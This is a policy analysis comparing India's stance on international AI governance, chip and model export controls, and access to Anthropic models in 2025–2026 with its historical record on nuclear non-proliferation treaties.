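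In New York on 22 September, the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides and urged developing countries to use existing platforms to raise their concerns, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). Four days later he told the General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he meant the freedom to decide which models to develop and how to use them.

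As far as the reports show, neither speech was a reply to the Finnish and Norwegian call. Taken literally, a right to decide which models to develop would conflict with an agreement that banned some models. It would not obviously conflict with a duty to test models before release, since a country could still develop any model it chose. Jaishankar did not say which kind of agreement he had in mind, and a speech to the General Assembly is a poor guide to such details.

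### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The main talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the CCW's expert group on these weapons in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the members, including India, adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

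India has resisted moving talks on autonomous weapons from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can outvote it. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with India, Belarus, Mali and Russia opposed. A year later 166 countries voted for a second resolution, and India abstained. India argues that the CCW is the right forum and that a binding treaty would be premature.

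Ghose made nearly the same argument about the forum for the test ban in 1996. India's preference for consensus may be sincere, but consensus also lets a country block unwanted limits on its weapons programmes. At early CCW meetings in the 2010s, Indian delegates warned that controls on autonomous weapons should not widen the technology gap between states. India had made essentially the same complaint about laboratory work under the test ban.

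India abstained on resolution 80/23, which addressed a narrower danger, the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. India sponsors its own resolution every year on reducing the danger of accidental nuclear use, so the abstention does not show that it wants machines involved in launch decisions. Any commitment under 80/23 would have fallen on the nine countries with nuclear weapons, including India, which has long preferred to describe its nuclear policies as voluntary. That may explain the abstention, though this is only an inference from India's earlier conduct.

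India also endorsed neither of the texts from the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started, the "call to action" in The Hague in 2023 and the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. Both were non-binding, and India was signing non-binding texts on civilian AI at about the same time. A text's lack of legal force was therefore not enough to win India's support when the text dealt with weapons. This is the clearest similarity to India's record on arms control, where it refused treaties that would have denied it a weapon it wanted.

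The latest CCW talks ended on 21 November 2026. Guterres had asked delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Most states wanted one, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The delegates agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Because the CCW works by consensus, India must at least have been willing to let the agreement pass. The agreement suited India's stated position well, since the talks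 stay in Geneva and no treaty is imminent.

### Old words and new ones

The words "universal", "non-discriminatory" and "consensus" recur in India's nuclear diplomacy, but none of them appears in the New Delhi AI declaration. On AI, Indian ministers instead talk about inclusion, capacity gaps and divides.

A demand for non-discriminatory rules means that the same rule must apply to everyone, or at least that no class of states may be exempt. Calling for inclusion still allows tiered obligations, in which countries have different duties, because inclusion concerns who shares in the benefits and takes part in decisions. India's language on civilian AI is about inclusion, so it is closer to what India says about climate change than to what it said about the NPT.

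India still used the older language in 2026 on biological weapons and nuclear disarmament. It may see civilian AI mainly as a matter of development, where different treatment usually helps it. Or it may have had nothing to object to yet, because no AI treaty has put it in a lower class. Both explanations fit everything India has said so far, but they predict different reactions to a treaty that limited what Indian developers could build.

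India has appealed to consensus and sovereignty in both nuclear and AI negotiations. Jaishankar's claim that each nation has a right to shape its own AI resembles India's objection in 1996 to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which could not take effect without India's ratification.

India has departed from universality on access to the most capable AI models. In a speech published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, an Indian leader said that access should be "broad and inclusive", and then that "democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical infrastructure. That would create a tier based on form of government, which would include India and exclude China. India attacked the NPT for creating a favoured class of countries, but it now accepts the idea of such a class, at least where India would belong to it.

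## How has India responded to limits on its access to AI chips and models?

India gives up nothing by saying that democratic nations should have access to the most capable models, as long as no supplier leaves India out. Since January 2025, American decisions have limited India's access first to chips and then to models. India's responses are the closest thing so far to a test of what its nuclear record predicts. The test is imperfect because suppliers can rank India without its consent, so these episodes can show how India reacts to a low rank but not whether it would sign a treaty that gave it one.

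### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that sorted the world into three tiers. The White House (2025) named no limits on sales to the top tier, 18 "key allies and partners". The bottom tier held 25 embargoed destinations, including China, by the count of the American law firm Steptoe. India was in the middle tier with everyone else.

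Each middle-tier country, whatever its population, could import chips under ordinary licences up to the same fixed total for 2025 to 2027. Beyond that, the US Commerce Department would normally refuse further licences. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the total as 790 million points of Total Processing Performance, a measure India later used in its own chip controls. That total is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

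Indian buyers had other routes, which Satya Shoova Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, describe in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025).

| Route | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each company | No licence needed |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for all of India, 2025 to 2027 | First come, first served |
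| Ordinary licences after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 for all of India, 2025 to 2027 | India aligns its export controls and technology security with the United States |
| Approved Indian company | 100,000 in 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027 | American security standards and no reliance on Chinese suppliers |

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights anyone can download, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). In the same announcement, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

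This aim resembled the NPT's division of states more closely than the chip limits did. A named group would host the most advanced work, and other states would receive its peaceful benefits under conditions. But the numerical limits left India a good deal of room. Sahu and Rao calculated that one approved Indian company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known. They also thought Washington would approve such a company only after the Indian government gave assurances, so the practical limit would have depended on diplomacy.

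By then, India belonged to three of the four export control regimes, but this had not put it in the top tier. Hsiao's *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties* places the decision in the context of India's long-standing ties with Russia. American officials do not appear to have publicly explained India's placement specifically.

### A mild protest and an early withdrawal

India's first public response was cautious. Three days after the announcement, unnamed officials said that several ministries were "evaluating the impact", according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). An official told the Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through iCET, a technology partnership led by the Indian and US national security advisers. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on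 AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* repeats the remark but wrongly describes the 50,000-chip limit as annual.

The government had reason to be calm, because it planned to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 chips through its own AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies had more to lose. Reliance Industries and Nvidia planned a data centre in Gujarat with one gigawatt of capacity, enough to power several hundred thousand H100s. The head of India's semiconductor industry association expected little effect in the short term but worried that uncertainty over licences would delay large projects.

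The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". India shared this complaint, but there is no evidence that its lobbying decided the matter. Nvidia and Oracle had attacked the rule publicly, and the new administration wanted to sell more American technology abroad.

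After the withdrawal, older American controls on chip sales stayed in place, and the department promised a replacement rule. American lawyers were still waiting for that rule in mid-January 2026, according to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026). By March, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) was describing a new American approach that combined tiered reviews of chip exports with packages of American hardware, software and security standards for foreign buyers.

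India therefore never had to operate under the diffusion rule, or decide whether extra chips were worth closer alignment with American export policy. Its response shows that it preferred private negotiation to public complaint, but only in a case where the limits were well above what the government itself planned to buy.

### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States launched its next grouping, Pax Silica, which coordinates AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It had no chip quotas, but India was again outside it at the start and sent nobody to the launch. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

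The Pax Silica declaration sets out shared aims more than duties, and an encyclopedia entry copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Pax Silica*, describes it as non-binding. Signatories affirm a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recall President Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology", according to the text reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The State Department says the group should reduce "coercive dependencies" and protect the materials and capabilities on which AI depends, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

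India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi AI summit, ten weeks after Pax Silica's launch. It also signed a joint statement with the United States on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". India's foreign ministry said the two texts reaffirmed a commitment to resilient supply chains and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026).

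Renewable Matter (2026) suggests that India joined Pax Silica because it wanted better access to AI chips and less reliance on Chinese supplies, while the United States was interested in India's 8.52 million tonnes of mostly unexploited rare earths and its growing chip industry. IANS's *India joining 'Pax Silica' will shape 21st century order* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited the semiconductor supply chain as his reason. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Indian media also treated the group as a semiconductor alliance, although the State Department had always presented it as mainly about AI.

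India may have joined Pax Silica partly to improve relations with the United States, with AI as a secondary motive. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) calls the signing another sign that the two countries were resetting ties after a turbulent year. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, connects it with disputes over trade and energy.

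Some commentators called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could put pressure on outsiders by controlling key points in the chip supply chain. India had complained about such supplier clubs for decades, but it joined this one quickly and without any obvious concession. Membership has since become less exclusive, and by August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF.

### The June 2026 order

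Four months after joining, India found that membership did not guarantee access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it disagreed that this justified a recall. Its other models stayed available.

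*Explained* (Lakshmi T, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted almost three weeks. Nobody appears to have measured the harm to India. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) mentions one Indian founder whose business the restriction affected directly, Saket Dandotia of the start-up Onetab.ai. It also cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. That figure helps explain the alarm, but it is a poor measure of the harm because most of those workers could go on using older models or other companies' products.

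The order affected British and Japanese users in the same way as Indian users, and in practice American users as well, so it is a poor test of how India reacts to a discriminatory rule. But it showed Indian officials that Washington could withdraw a commercial model overnight.

India took its case to international meetings, including those of the G7, of which it is not a member. Yadav summarises its argument as a call for "broad and equitable" access to protect hospitals, banks and public services from cyberattacks. Together with its claim for democracies, this meant India was asking both for wider access and to be among the first countries to get it.

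### The assurance from Washington

India had a chance to raise the matter privately at the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 June while the models were still offline. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, led the delegation. He said afterwards that India could not build on a technology if there were "abrupt cutoffs", and that the Americans had said that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

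Krishnan put it differently in an interview with the South China Morning Post, saying American officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

The first promise covers access more generally, but only for "trusted partners". Neither government appears to have published a definition of that term or confirmed in writing that India qualifies. The second promise protects access that India already has, but does not oblige the United States to provide the next model.

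The American account was vaguer. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions". In ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely to India and other trusted partners. He did not repeat the assurance about cut-offs, so it rests almost entirely on the word of one Indian official, who had a reason to report success and qualified his statement with "I think".

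Two days after the summit, Anthropic announced that the US government had let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). This replaced a ban on all foreigners with selective access, at least for a few days. On 30 June, Indian government sources told ANI that the United States was still working through its approvals and that India was supporting its own models to achieve "strategic autonomy".

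### Access to Mythos for cyber defence

India had been negotiating since April over access to a related model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, whose first list included no Indian organisations.

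Indian companies were the first in the country to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos. Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm were pressing Anthropic for it by mid-April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). By the end of the month, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had confirmed that the IT ministry was talking to the US administration and Anthropic, as Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports. The talks focused on "fair access", according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

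Selected Indian organisations were the first to get access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in early June, including some in India and 14 other countries. Fewer than ten were Indian, and these included both government agencies and companies, according to unnamed sources cited in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations have made the names public. The order of 12 June named Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, so by Anthropic's account it should not have affected this group.

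CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, waited longer for access. On 3 July, Krishnan said India was still in talks with the US about joining Glasswing to test critical systems against the model, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, he said that access required a formal process and that US export restrictions remained a hurdle. Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" to practise with other models.

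Officials played down the harm from waiting for Mythos, but reports differ on what their figure of 60 to 70% measures. In the report of 3 July, Krishnan said existing models could do that share of the testing. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) gives it as the share of Mythos's capability that the substitutes have. The difference matters because a model could complete most of the routine tests and still miss the flaws India wanted Mythos to find.

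In early November, IT ministry sources, again unnamed, said that CERT-In had gained access, seven months after the programme began. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes them as saying that the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Anthropic has not described the terms, so it is impossible to tell whether India promised anything in return, such as limits on who may use the model or what they may do with its findings.

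### How much India depends on foreign suppliers

India negotiates while dependent on other countries for both chips and models. American chips power even some of the projects it presents as sovereign. In February 2026 G42, a technology group owned by the United Arab Emirates, agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. It will be among the country's most powerful AI systems. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, notes that Emirati money will pay for the machine and Indian rules will govern its data. The chips will still be American. She also cites a finding that Nvidia alone supplied processors to 52% of the AI infrastructure projects tracked worldwide, so India's reliance on American chips is not unusual.

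Indian businesses depend on foreign developers for the most capable models. Tata Consultancy Services plans to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries, according to Anthropic. Indian customers can use Claude from Amazon data centres inside India, which keeps their data in the country but does not secure their access, because the June order applied according to the user's nationality, regardless of where the servers were.

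Models are also easier to withdraw than chips. A chip already in an Indian data centre will keep working if the supplier stops selling, but a supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers the same day. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, and many of the best are Chinese. During the June shutdown, Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, according to Lakshmi T. Using Chinese models would make the Indian government reliant on its main rival's technology, though the supplier could not recall a downloaded copy.

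### Build a frontier model or bargain with the market?

The shutdown strengthened calls for India to train its own frontier model. Yadav, who teaches at a Mumbai business school, calls this the wrong lesson. He argues that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to support one, and that trying would divert money from applying AI cheaply in farming, health and regional languages, which India does well. The IndiaAI Mission already rents computing power to start-ups and researchers for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar, compared with a global price of $2.50 to $3.

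In his view, India should use its market as leverage instead. It has more AI users and developers than any country except the United States and China, which makes it too large a market for any global AI company to ignore. He thinks India should spread its purchases among several companies and countries, and use its standing to push for lasting rules on access.

This plan is weak because a large market gives India influence over companies, but a government ordered the June suspension. Anthropic opposed the order, yet all its customers lost access, including Americans. India also made up only 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Lakshmi T, a share that is useful in a negotiation but not decisive. Dandotia acknowledged the plan's limits in Yadav's article, saying that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence".

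Building its own model would protect India from suddenly losing access to someone else's, but India would still depend on imported chips to train it and would be exposed to new chip rules. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence". The Indian government seems to be both supporting Indian models and seeking assurances from Washington. The Indian models that Yadav describes are for local languages and public services, so they do not yet replace the models that India asked the Americans not to cut off.

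### The nuclear pattern again

India has responded much as it did when it sought the 2008 waiver, by asking the leading supplier to move it into a better class of countries without insisting that the supplier abolish the classes. The phrase "trusted partners" suits this approach, as "responsible" nuclear power did before, because India can claim that status on its record and argue that its rivals lack it.

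The assurance on AI also resembles the American promise of reactor fuel. The two governments disagreed about whether that promise would still hold after a nuclear test, but it was at least in a published document. As far as anyone outside the talks can tell, the AI assurance is only oral. It would be least reliable if the United States feared for its national security, which is also the most likely reason for another cut-off.

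India has protested much less over AI restrictions than it did over nuclear ones. No Indian official seems to have called the chip tiers "apartheid" or a "technology denial regime". One reason may be that the AI exclusions were short. India waited 34 years for nuclear trade, but only ten weeks to join Pax Silica and seven months for CERT-In's access to Mythos. It also had good reason to avoid a public quarrel while it was repairing relations with Washington.

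The more important difference is what India has to give up for access. India went without most nuclear trade for decades to keep the option of building a bomb. No American AI rule has yet made it choose between access and something it values as highly. The diffusion rule came closest, with its demands on security standards and Chinese suppliers, but it lapsed before India had to decide whether to accept them. These episodes support the prediction that India will bargain for a higher tier, but they do not show which obligations it would accept to stay there.

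Even that support is modest, because almost any country that depended on American chips and models would have complained about losing them and asked for better terms, whatever its nuclear history. A better test would be a US offer of reliable access in return for a limit on Indian models or inspections of Indian data centres, but no such offer is on the public record.

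## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for India and AI?

Writers who take nuclear treaties as a model for AI sometimes overlook India's response to them. The Wilson Center's *Datums for Peace* (2024) suggests that South Asian states might build trust by joining binding agreements like the NPT, but does not mention that India and Pakistan refused to join it. Indian writers know this history well but disagree about whether refusing was a mistake. This disagreement matters for predicting India's response to AI agreements, because officials who think refusing served India well are more likely to refuse again.

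### Two Indian readings of the nuclear record

C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign policy scholar, thinks the nuclear policy harmed India, and he drew three lessons from it for AI in a December 2023 Indian Express column. First, he argued that India's constant calls for disarmament by a set date had stopped it from thinking clearly about the role of nuclear weapons, and that keeping the weapons option open without using it had hurt the country. Second, he argued that India had neglected American help. He repeated a former foreign secretary's account that President Kennedy offered in the early 1960s to help India build a bomb before China did. Third, he wrote that there is no such thing as "Indian physics" and warned against India's habit of claiming a separate path in technology.

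Raja Mohan returned to the subject during the New Delhi AI summit, in a column reposted as yojnaupdate24's *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026). In 1955 Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and Western countries helped him build India's programme. By the mid-1970s India was isolated and the programme had stagnated. China and South Korea started civil nuclear power later but now lead in selling reactors to developing countries. According to Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026), Raja Mohan wants India to build its own AI capability and deepen its partnership with the United States.

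China and South Korea are Raja Mohan's best evidence, but they took opposite routes. South Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1975, while China had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. Suppliers could accept either status. India could have followed South Korea only by giving up the weapons option, and by 1968 it was too late to follow China. India's isolation came from its 1974 test and its refusal of full-scope safeguards, and probably had little to do with its disarmament speeches. Raja Mohan's case against keeping the weapons option open is therefore stronger than his case against idealism.

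Bharat Karnad, an Indian strategist who favours a larger arsenal, also blames idealism but draws a different lesson. In *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes* (2023), he complains that Nehru's campaign led to the 1963 test ban, which left India with only the more expensive option of underground tests. He thinks India should have tested and built weapons in 1964, when it became able to. His argument, applied to AI, would favour building a capability before agreeing to any limit on it.

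Mahima Sikand, an Indian diplomat, takes a more favourable view. In *Lessons from the NPT Regime for India* (2024), a research proposal presented at Stanford, she wrote that India's position in the NPT negotiations "is widely recognized as having paid dividends". She did not say what the dividends were or offer evidence for them. The most obvious is the 2008 waiver, and other writers have argued for broader benefits. Open's *The Global Swing State* argues that the 1998 tests exposed the failure of American sanctions and pressure, after which Washington began to reverse its policy. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) concludes from nuclear, space, defence and computing cases that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building their own capabilities.

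But India waited 34 years for the waiver, and got it from an American president who wanted a strategic partner. The gain also depended on other countries accepting the rules India refused, since an exemption is worth little if nobody else is bound. India may also be less able to withstand being denied technology in AI. Takshashila finds that denial works when several countries together control the supply chain, the target cannot easily adapt, and no other partner is available. India could design and build its own reactors, but it cannot soon make its own advanced chips, and Chinese models are an awkward substitute for American ones.

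Raja Mohan judges India's nuclear refusal by the lost years of civil nuclear industry, while those who view it favourably point to the weapons and the eventual exemption. His measure suits AI better, because most of what India wants from AI is civilian. Sikand's remark is more useful as a sign of what officials believe. If Indian diplomats widely think that refusal worked, they will be more willing to refuse again, whether or not they are right. However, one diplomat's remark is weak evidence that the belief is widespread.

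Indian commentators still favour a separate path. *India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, from India's World, calls for India to shape a "third, or middle, path" between safety-centred frameworks and state control. In *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, Prabhu and Mathur (2026) want India to compete in AI but also to study how the human brain does so much on about 20 watts. The government, however, has lately acted more as Raja Mohan advised, most clearly by joining Pax Silica.

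### What has changed since 1968

By 1968 India could produce plutonium for a bomb. Ishan Mukherjee's student paper, which draws on Perkovich's history, describes the CIRUS reactor, the Phoenix plant that extracted plutonium from its spent fuel, and the metallurgists who later made the core of the 1974 device. India has nothing comparable in AI. According to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026), the IndiaAI Mission had allocated 9.3 million hours on AI chips by July 2026. If all those hours were on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for training, they would add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly an eighth of the training compute at which a single closed model came under the American diffusion rule.

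India would therefore give up much less by accepting a limit on frontier models than it would have by signing the NPT, which makes acceptance more likely. This could change if India approached the frontier, because its attitude to limits might then harden, as its attitude to test bans did between 1963 and 1996. Lan's *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that India recently unveiled its own series of models, "Chariot-1". But *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". Vincent Belinga, a World Bank economist, advises India to invest in frontier capabilities only selectively, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026).

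Private companies lead AI development, whereas the Indian state ran its nuclear programme in secret. The Atomic Energy Commission answered directly to Nehru, and Mukherjee recounts that when the finance minister asked for a report on its spending, Nehru gave him only a summary. Foreign inspection threatened that secrecy. India has been more relaxed about its private chemical plants, which international inspectors have visited since the 1990s. It would probably accept duties on AI companies more readily than duties on a state weapons programme, especially while the companies most affected are foreign. A commentary from IMPRI, an Indian research institute, considers the fear that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos as it might have used its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A government that fears this has reason to want rules for the leading developers. None of this would apply to military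 AI, where India has resisted even non-binding texts.

AI also has far more civilian uses than plutonium. Raja Mohan points out that nuclear power never delivered the cheap electricity its supporters promised, while AI could change the whole economy. India is still at an early stage of adopting AI, with only 3.5% of firms paying for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States (Basu, 2026, *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*). AI's wide range of uses makes India less likely to accept limits on what its companies may build or deploy. It also makes losing foreign supplies more damaging, which should make India more willing to accept conditions attached to access.

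The speed of change in AI makes India less likely to accept permanent rules. The NPT could keep a 1967 cut-off for decades because the set of countries with the bomb changed slowly. In AI, even a domestic consultation can fall behind. On 8 October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a consultation paper would appear within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the paper was late by 6 December and that the ministry cited developments in advanced models. This gives India good reason to avoid fixed technical limits that it cannot revise. The NPT's permanent extension in 1995, which hardened India's position, is another reason. India would find it easier to accept an agreement that expired or came up for review.

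The United States led the nuclear embargo on India but is now its main technology partner. Rhodium expects India's alignment with an American-led coalition to depend partly on what Washington offers. It lists reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied production among India's demands. India is therefore more likely than in 1968 to accept an arrangement that Washington supports, and less likely to join one that it opposes. The Trump administration has opposed calls to halt AI development.

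Indian analysts have doubts about the United States as a partner. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that India does not benefit when access to chips depends on "the policy mood of the US administration". After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, a member of the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, said India would have to become self-reliant in technology, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India*. Konark Bhandari writes in *Export Controls* that India has historically balanced membership of export control regimes with strategic independence, and that American unilateralism could complicate this. The partnership may be the most important change, but it could also be the quickest to reverse.

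### Where the four explanations disagree

India's refusal to sign the NPT in 1968 has been explained by principle, security, status and the wish to keep a weapons option. All four explanations are consistent with the refusal, because the treaty put India in a lower class of states, left China armed and would have closed the weapons option. But they predict different responses to some AI agreements. The table takes each explanation in its simplest form and assumes that nothing else influences India.

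| Hypothetical AI agreement | Principle | Security | Status | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compute cap for all members, far above any Indian model, with China outside | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| A closed list of countries that may train frontier models, with India and China both on it | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A permanent cap for everyone, China included, just below what Indian developers plan to train | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
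| A lower class for India, with reliable access to foreign models and freedom to build its own | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

An Indian proposal resembles the case in the first row. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes that India rally developing countries behind a global cap of 10^28 operations for training a model, initially for ten years with reviews every five. It calls this an "inverse" NPT because it would restrain the countries in the lead. By the article's figures, the cap is 100,000 times what current Indian models use. India could support the cap out of principle or because it would not constrain India, so its support would be weak evidence of its motives unless China stayed out.

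India's past decisions offer rough parallels to each row. India signed the 1963 test ban even though China rejected it. That counts against the security explanation, although China had not yet tested a bomb. India's claim that democracies should have the most capable models counts against the explanation based on principle. The nearest parallel to the last row is the 2008 waiver, when India accepted nuclear trade without formal equality, which neither the principle nor the status explanation would predict.

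The CTBT is the best parallel to the third row, because it applied the same rules to every country and India refused it when it had weapon designs to test. But a stricter principle, that even equal rules are unfair if they preserve other countries' lead, would also explain the refusal. If India made the same objection to a compute cap, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was defending fairness or its own plans.

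The option explanation fits these parallels best. The status explanation has some support from the 2026 summit, where India cast itself as a moral voice for smaller developing countries, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* criticises the government for seeming content with a seat at the table and investment from large technology companies, instead of championing a fairer system. But a seat brings influence as well as prestige, so wanting one is compatible with all the explanations.

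### The autumn debate on slowing AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. This gave India an occasion to state its view on limits on frontier models, although nobody had presented it with an agreement.

India's IT ministry saw no reason to slow the country's AI work. "We are not at the frontier end of it," ministry sources said on 21 September, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models, and wanted models and applications that would work for its people. They also said the government was tightening its rules on reporting AI incidents. The analysts who spoke to CNA took much the same view.

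The sources neither complained that a pause would be discriminatory nor made their position depend on China. They also volunteered that India was behind, which a government concerned mainly with status would be reluctant to do. Their answer fits the option explanation, because it left Indian developers free to continue. But India gave up nothing by giving it, and officials have spoken differently elsewhere. In June the ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched an Indian video-generation model as proof that India "won't be second to anybody" in such efforts, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).

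The ministry's reasoning is also consistent with a threshold tier, in which only frontier developers would have to slow down or submit to tests. The ministry did not say whether India would accept those duties if an Indian company reached the frontier.

Other Indians wanted a more active policy. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, proposed that India open talks on a temporary pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies and capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt. He added that without wider access to AI, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". The complaint resembles India's objection to the test ban, but the government has not adopted it.

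Ajay Kumar proposed that India write capability thresholds into its own regulations, with stricter tests for more capable systems. In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), he compared this to safety rules for nuclear material and biosafety levels for pathogens. Vaishnaw had recently questioned how far that comparison goes, saying that safety is much easier to imagine for a physical technology such as nuclear power than for AI. His point is about technical safety, but it also affects treaties. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but governments still disagree about what to measure in an AI model, so India would have more room to dispute an AI threshold than a nuclear one.

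A Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. India could respond by joining AI negotiations early, as it did with nuclear treaty talks in 1965 and 1994. It then refused to sign both resulting treaties, so taking an active part in AI talks would not reliably show that India will sign an agreement.

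### A handful of linked decisions

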